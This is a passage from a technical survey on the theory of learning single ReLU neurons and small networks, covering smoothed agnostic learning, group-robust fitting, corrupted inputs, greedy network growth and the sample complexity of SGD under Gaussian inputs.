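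Koehler and Wu prove that polynomial regression competes with the smoothed optimum for halfspaces in time d^(Õ(1/τ²)·log(1/ε)) if the inputs have Gaussian-like tails. For exponential tails, the exponent of d in their bound is exp(Õ(log(1/ε)/τ)). *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2026) shows that the first bound is nearly optimal, because SQ algorithms need complexity d^Ω(1/τ² + log(1/ε)) even for Gaussian inputs when τ ≥ ε. Without smoothing, the exponent is of order 1/ε².

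In the Gaussian case, the upper bound is a short calculation with the noise operator. Up to a rescaling of the input, averaging f(x + τz) over z is the same as applying T_ρ with ρ = 1/√(1 + τ²). Each Hermite coefficient of degree k shrinks by a factor (1 + τ²)^(−k/2), so it is enough that

K ≥ 2·ln(1/ε)/ln(1 + τ²).

At ε = 0.01, this is about 926 for τ = 0.1 and 42 for τ = 0.5, while the formula for the unsmoothed halfspace, 1/ε², gives 10,000. The lower bound for the smoothed halfspace uses the same duality between polynomial approximation and hidden functions as the bounds for single neurons.

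Both papers state these results for yes-or-no labels, but the Gaussian calculation extends to squared error. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged neuron E[σ(w·(x + τz))] has at most the average error of the perturbed neurons. A polynomial that matches the averaged neuron's error therefore meets the smoothed benchmark. For the ReLU, smoothing lowers the required degree from order ε^(−4/3) to order log(1/ε)/τ². The gain is small at moderate accuracy, since the unsmoothed ReLU needs a degree of only about 56 at ε = 0.01. Smoothing also raises the benchmark error, from 0 to about 0.005 at τ = 0.1 for a noiseless ReLU with a unit weight vector.

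### Data from several groups

The guarantees so far apply to inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose instead that the data come from G known groups whose proportions may change later. A neuron with error 0.01 on a group that makes up 90% of the data and 0.5 on a group that makes up the other 10% has an average error of 0.059, but it performs badly if the smaller group becomes common.

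Cao and colleagues therefore minimize the error under the worst weighting of the groups:

min over w of max over λ of Σ λ_i·L_i(w) − ν·D(λ).

Here L_i is the squared error on group i, the weights λ_i are nonnegative and add up to 1, and D is an optional penalty for unequal weights. Let v be the best weight vector for this objective, and let OPT_m be its error on its worst group. From about d/ε² samples per group, their algorithm finds a vector ŵ with

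‖ŵ − v‖² ≤ C·OPT_m + ε.

Since σ is Lipschitz and the inputs have bounded variance in every direction, this also bounds the error of ŵ on every group by a constant multiple of OPT_m + ε.

The activation must be convex and meet the conditions of the sharpness argument, which exclude the sigmoid. The ReLU meets both requirements. Every group must have exponential tails and satisfy the margin condition for every weight vector, not only for v, because the algorithm has to make progress under whatever weighting it currently uses.

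The algorithm alternates between shifting the weights λ towards groups with a large error and moving w to reduce the error under weights extrapolated from the recent changes in λ. It takes about √G/ε rounds without a penalty and about log(1/ε)/√ν rounds with a large enough one. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) earlier considered shifts that reweight individual examples, but its analysis requires a large penalty and a bound on the fourth moment of the loss.

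### Corrupted inputs

These guarantees all hold when an adversary can choose the labels but not the inputs. If the adversary can also move inputs, it can change the surrogate gradient by far more than √OPT, because a single example placed far enough from the origin can dominate the average.

Das and colleagues give an algorithm for GELU, Swish, tanh and the logistic sigmoid that tolerates a small fraction η of such examples if the rest have Gaussian inputs and mean-zero label noise. Its starting vector has an error of order η^(1/4), which gradient descent reduces to order s·√η, where s² is the variance of the label noise. The algorithm runs in Õ(nd) time.

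At η = 0.01 and s = 1, these rates are 0.32 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. For monotone activations and Gaussian label noise, Das and colleagues cite an earlier method that achieves the optimal rate s·η·log(1/η), about 0.046 here, but has no bound on its running time.

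## From one neuron to networks

A two-layer network outputs a weighted sum of neurons, a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x). One way to train it is to add neurons one at a time, fitting each one to the residual left by the earlier ones. Each fit is an agnostic single-neuron problem, even if a network generated the labels without noise, because the outputs of the other neurons act as label noise that depends on x.

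### A sum of two ReLUs

Let u and v be unit vectors, and let the labels be

y = max(0, u·x) + max(0, v·x).

Two neurons fit these labels exactly. If a learner fits only one of them, say max(0, u·x), the error term is ξ = max(0, v·x). This error has mean square 1/2, is never negative, and correlates with x, so results for mean-zero noise do not apply.

For two unit vectors at angle θ, an integral in polar coordinates gives the average product of their ReLUs as

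(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/(2π),

which is 0.5 at 0°, 0.159 at 90° and 0 at 180°. From this we can compute the error of every single ReLU. The table compares the best constant, the best ReLU, and the ReLU that minimizes the surrogate loss, whose weight vector is 2·E[yx] = u + v.

| Angle between u and v | Best constant | Best ReLU (OPT) | Surrogate's ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.972 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
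| 90° | 0.682 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| 120° | 0.472 | 0.367 | 0.391 |
| 180° | 0.363 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

When u and v are 90° apart, the best ReLU points halfway between them. The surrogate finds this direction exactly, and its error is 3% above OPT. But the direction is 45° from both neurons that produced the labels. A ReLU along u has error at least 0.449, so a good single-neuron learner should not be expected to return u or v.

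At 180° the labels are |u·x|, so E[yx] = 0 and the surrogate's minimizer is the zero vector. GLMtron started at zero therefore stays there. Predicting 0 gives an error of 1, which is 2·OPT and well within the surrogate's guarantee of 5.8·OPT.

### Fitting what is left

Suppose the learner has found the best ReLU at 90° and now fits a second one to the residual, which has mean square 0.177. The best second neuron lies about 97° from the first and reduces the error to 0.124, and refitting both output weights lowers it to 0.120. The pair u and v would have reduced it to zero, so greedy fitting needs more neurons than the network that generated the data, even when every step is optimal.

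A constant-factor guarantee is too weak to ensure any progress here. Adding no second neuron leaves an error of 0.177, 1.43 times the error with the best one. A learner that returns the zero function therefore meets any guarantee with C ≥ 1.43. In general, C·OPT is below the residual's mean square only if a single neuron explains more than 1 − 1/C of that mean square. For C = 5.8 this threshold is 83%, but the best second neuron explains 30%. A learner can meet the guarantee at every step and still leave a constant share of the labels unexplained.

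Greedy training needs a guarantee on correlation instead. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) analyzes the Frank–Wolfe method, which also appeared in the SQ lower bounds. With the squared loss, each step adds the neuron most correlated with the residual. If the absolute values of the target network's output weights sum to A, the squared error after t steps is of order A²/t. If each step only achieves at least a fraction 1/κ of the largest possible correlation, a modified procedure with a total weight limit of κA still competes with every network of total weight A. With κ = 2, a limit of 4 is enough to compete with the two-ReLU network above.

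However, no efficient SQ algorithm can provide such steps for arbitrary residuals. In the hidden-direction examples from the lower bounds, finding a neuron with any fixed fraction of the best neuron's correlation would be enough to distinguish the labels from coin flips. Bach shows that, for arbitrary inputs and step activations, even approximating the correlation to within a constant factor is NP-hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the greedy argument as a proof that small networks exist and leaves open how to train them.

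Driving the training error to zero is easier. *Growing Tiny Networks* (2024) proves that there is always a single ReLU neuron whose addition reduces the training loss, so greedy growth never gets stuck. Under further assumptions, including a polynomial activation of very high degree, a variant of its method fits n examples exactly after adding at most n neurons. However, a network with one neuron per example can memorize the labels, so this result does not bound the error on new inputs.

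### Positive sums of ReLUs

The residuals of a real network are not arbitrary, and an algorithm can use their structure. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, study noiseless labels

f(x) = Σ β_i·max(0, w_i·x), with m unit vectors w_i and all β_i ≥ 0.

For Gaussian inputs, the algorithm finds a function h whose root-mean-square distance from f is at most ε times the root mean square of f. Its sample size and running time are polynomial in d, m and 1/ε, however close together the hidden vectors are. Earlier algorithms took time superpolynomial in m or in 1/ε. The algorithm also tolerates independent mean-zero label noise.

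The output has the form

h(x) = g·x + Σ α_j·|v_j·x|,

with at most m absolute values. Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), h is a linear function plus at most 2m ReLUs. The learner is improper, but its output is about as compact as the target.

This form comes from the identity max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The average E[yx] equals ½·Σ β_i·w_i, so subtracting E[yx]·x from the labels leaves ½·Σ β_i·|w_i·x|. The learner then only has to find each w_i up to sign.

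The two orthogonal ReLUs show why this requires high-degree averages. The degree-2 Hermite average of the labels is proportional to uuᵀ + vvᵀ. This matrix treats all directions in the plane of u and v alike, so it reveals the plane but neither vector. The degree-4 average is a tensor. Multiplying it twice by a random vector z gives a matrix proportional to

(z·u)²·uuᵀ + (z·v)²·vvᵀ,

whose eigenvectors are u and v unless the two weights happen to be equal. If z·u is twice z·v, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. At degree 12, with ten multiplications by z, the ratio is 1,024 to 1. Such amplification isolates one group of nearby vectors even when the w_i are not orthogonal.

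The full algorithm has four stages:

1. Draw many random vectors z and compute the top eigenvector for each. With high probability, every w_i that matters is close to some vector in the resulting list. Choosing complex z keeps the estimation error small enough for polynomially many samples.
2. For each candidate v̂, keep mainly examples with small v̂·x. On these examples the difference between w_i and v̂ dominates, so repeating stage 1 finds the direction in which to move v̂.
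3. Discard candidates that are far from every w_i, and merge near-duplicates until at most m remain. Repeat stages 2 and 3 for about log(m/ε) rounds.
4. Fit the coefficients α_j by linear regression.

Stage 3 uses the average of y·h_p(v̂·x) for a large even p, which is proportional to Σ β_i·(v̂·w_i)^p. Because every β_i is positive, the terms cannot cancel, and a large value means that v̂ is close to some hidden vector. With signed weights, two nearby neurons can cancel almost completely. In the alternating-sign networks from the SQ lower bounds, all the low-degree terms cancel.

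The algorithm uses only correlational statistical queries (CSQ), so Diakonikolas and colleagues note that known CSQ lower bounds for signed networks rule out a direct extension. It remains open whether another polynomial-time algorithm can learn signed sums without biases. They cite a proof that learning signed sums with biases and a little Gaussian label noise is cryptographically hard.

### Positive networks with arbitrary labels

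Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, gives an agnostic guarantee for the same kind of network, with total output weight at most 1. Write g(x) = E[y | x] for the average label at x. The error of the best network with m neurons then splits into two parts,

OPT = V + A,

where V = E[(y − g(x))²] is random noise that no predictor can remove, and A is the squared distance from g to the closest positive network. The learner's error is at most

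V + C·m³·log^(9/2)(2m/ε)·A + ε.

Only the approximation error A is multiplied by a factor larger than 1. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, m, 1/ε and a known bound on E[y²]. It returns a positive ReLU network with on the order of m·log(1/ε) neurons and total weight at most 1.

The surrogate loss gives the same separation for one neuron. Random noise averages out of E[ξx], so only the part of ξ predictable from x can move the minimizer. The earlier bound of 5.8·OPT for the ReLU therefore improves to V + 5.8·A. If V = 0.04 and A = 0.0004, the bound falls from 0.234 to 0.042.

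For networks, the factor on A is much larger. At m = 2 and ε = 0.01, it is about 25,000 even with C = 1, so A must be below 4·10^(−7) to keep the middle term under 0.01. The theorem allows a lot of random noise but very little systematic deviation from a positive network. If A = 0, a second algorithm reaches V + ε with at most m + min(m, d) neurons.

To fit the network under arbitrary labels, Zheng makes the problem convex. The sign of u·x determines whether max(0, u·x) is active. If w is a direction close to u, the learner can use the sign of w·x instead, which makes the predictor linear in u. The two signs disagree only on inputs where u·x is small. When u and w are 0.1 radians apart, this substitution has a squared error of 0.0002, compared with 0.0049 for replacing u by w altogether. The learner fits these linear pieces with a convex program, then converts the result to a positive network.

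The proof needs positive weights so that contributions from different neurons do not cancel. It also assumes Gaussian inputs and neurons without biases.

### Training a network on a single neuron

In the opposite problem, one neuron generates the labels and the learner trains a network. The extra neurons help because they start from many random directions, some better aligned with the hidden vector v than others. Once they have aligned with v, the output layer can also combine neurons with different biases to approximate an unknown activation. The results below assume Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on x only through v·x, apart from independent noise.

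The number of samples depends on the information exponent k* and on the generative exponent, here called s*. The table gives this number, up to logarithmic factors, for h₃, which has k* = 3 and s* = 1, and for t²·e^(−t²), which has k* = s* = 4.

| Training method | Samples | h₃ | t²·e^(−t²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with new examples at every step | d^max(k*−1, 1) | d² | d³ |
| SGD with reused batches (Lee and colleagues) | d^max(s*−1, 1) | d | d³ |
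| Perturbed weights and modified loss (Chen and colleagues) | d^max(s*/2, 1) | d | d² |

Reusing a batch changes the exponent because the second step applies a nonlinear function to the label. Suppose a neuron starts at w = 0 and takes a step of size η on the example (x, y). Ignoring the term that doesn't involve y, w·x is now ησ′(0)·‖x‖²·y. The second gradient on the same example contains y·σ′(w·x)·x, so σ′ is applied to a multiple of y. This doesn't happen when every step uses new examples. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on h₃. With one reused batch, it reached a low test error from roughly d samples, while online SGD failed to find the direction even with more than d².

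*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) finds that standard SGD needs about d^max(k*−1, 1) steps, which matches the first row of the table. Its argument does not rely on the SQ model.

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) closes the remaining gap to the SQ lower bound for every s*. At each step, the algorithm averages the gradients computed at many noisy copies of a neuron's weight vector. The copies are nearly orthogonal, so the sampling errors in their gradients largely cancel, while the components along v add up. For t²·e^(−t²) at d = 100, the sample count falls from about 10⁶ to 10⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the paper's experiments with this function, the required sample count also grew roughly like d².

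The theorem's training procedure differs a lot from ordinary practice. The designer must know s* to choose a Hermite polynomial of that degree as the activation and a special loss that transforms the labels. The output weights stay tiny and fixed so that the neurons barely influence one another. About log d neurons suffice, but each needs around d^((s*+1)/2) copies, and training takes about d^(s*+1/2) gradient evaluations in total, or 10⁹ in the example. The guarantee covers only the neurons' alignment with v and does not allow adversarial labels.

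For targets that depend on several directions, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that training one layer after the other needs about d samples and d² time under generic conditions. This efficiency requires training the first layer for more than a constant number of steps.

### Practical data and practical networks

The hardness results apply to the worst possible labels. Their proofs use parities, rapid waves and sign patterns chosen so that simple averages contain no information about the neuron. Labels for photographs or text need not have this property, and the theorems provide no test for it. The results also define success relative to the best single neuron, which matters little to someone who can use a larger network. For example, the sum of two ReLUs fits the labels |u·x| perfectly, while no single ReLU has an error below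 0.5.

The guarantees depend on the inputs being Gaussian. A standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so a learner can find out which directions matter only from the labels. Real inputs often contain such information themselves. For example, image networks learn filters that respond to edges, and *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) points out that independent component analysis finds similar filters without labels, by searching for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Gaussian inputs have no such directions. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) also finds that networks learn increasingly high-order statistics of their inputs during training, all of which are trivial for a standard Gaussian.

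Non-Gaussian inputs can make learning harder or easier. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) studies artificial inputs of size N in which the phases of the Fourier components carry the relevant information. If all directions have equal variance, online SGD needs more than order N³ samples to detect this information. If the variances follow a power law, as they do in natural images, a number of samples nearly linear in N is enough. A bound for inputs with equal variances can therefore greatly overestimate the number of samples needed for images.

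Some predictions for Gaussian inputs also hold for other inputs. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) reports that replacing many kinds of non-Gaussian inputs with Gaussian ones of the same covariance left the lowest achievable error unchanged. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, theory and experiment disagreed when samples were few, which the paper attributes to a few directions with unusually large variance. The labels in these experiments came from random networks, so they are also far from the worst case.
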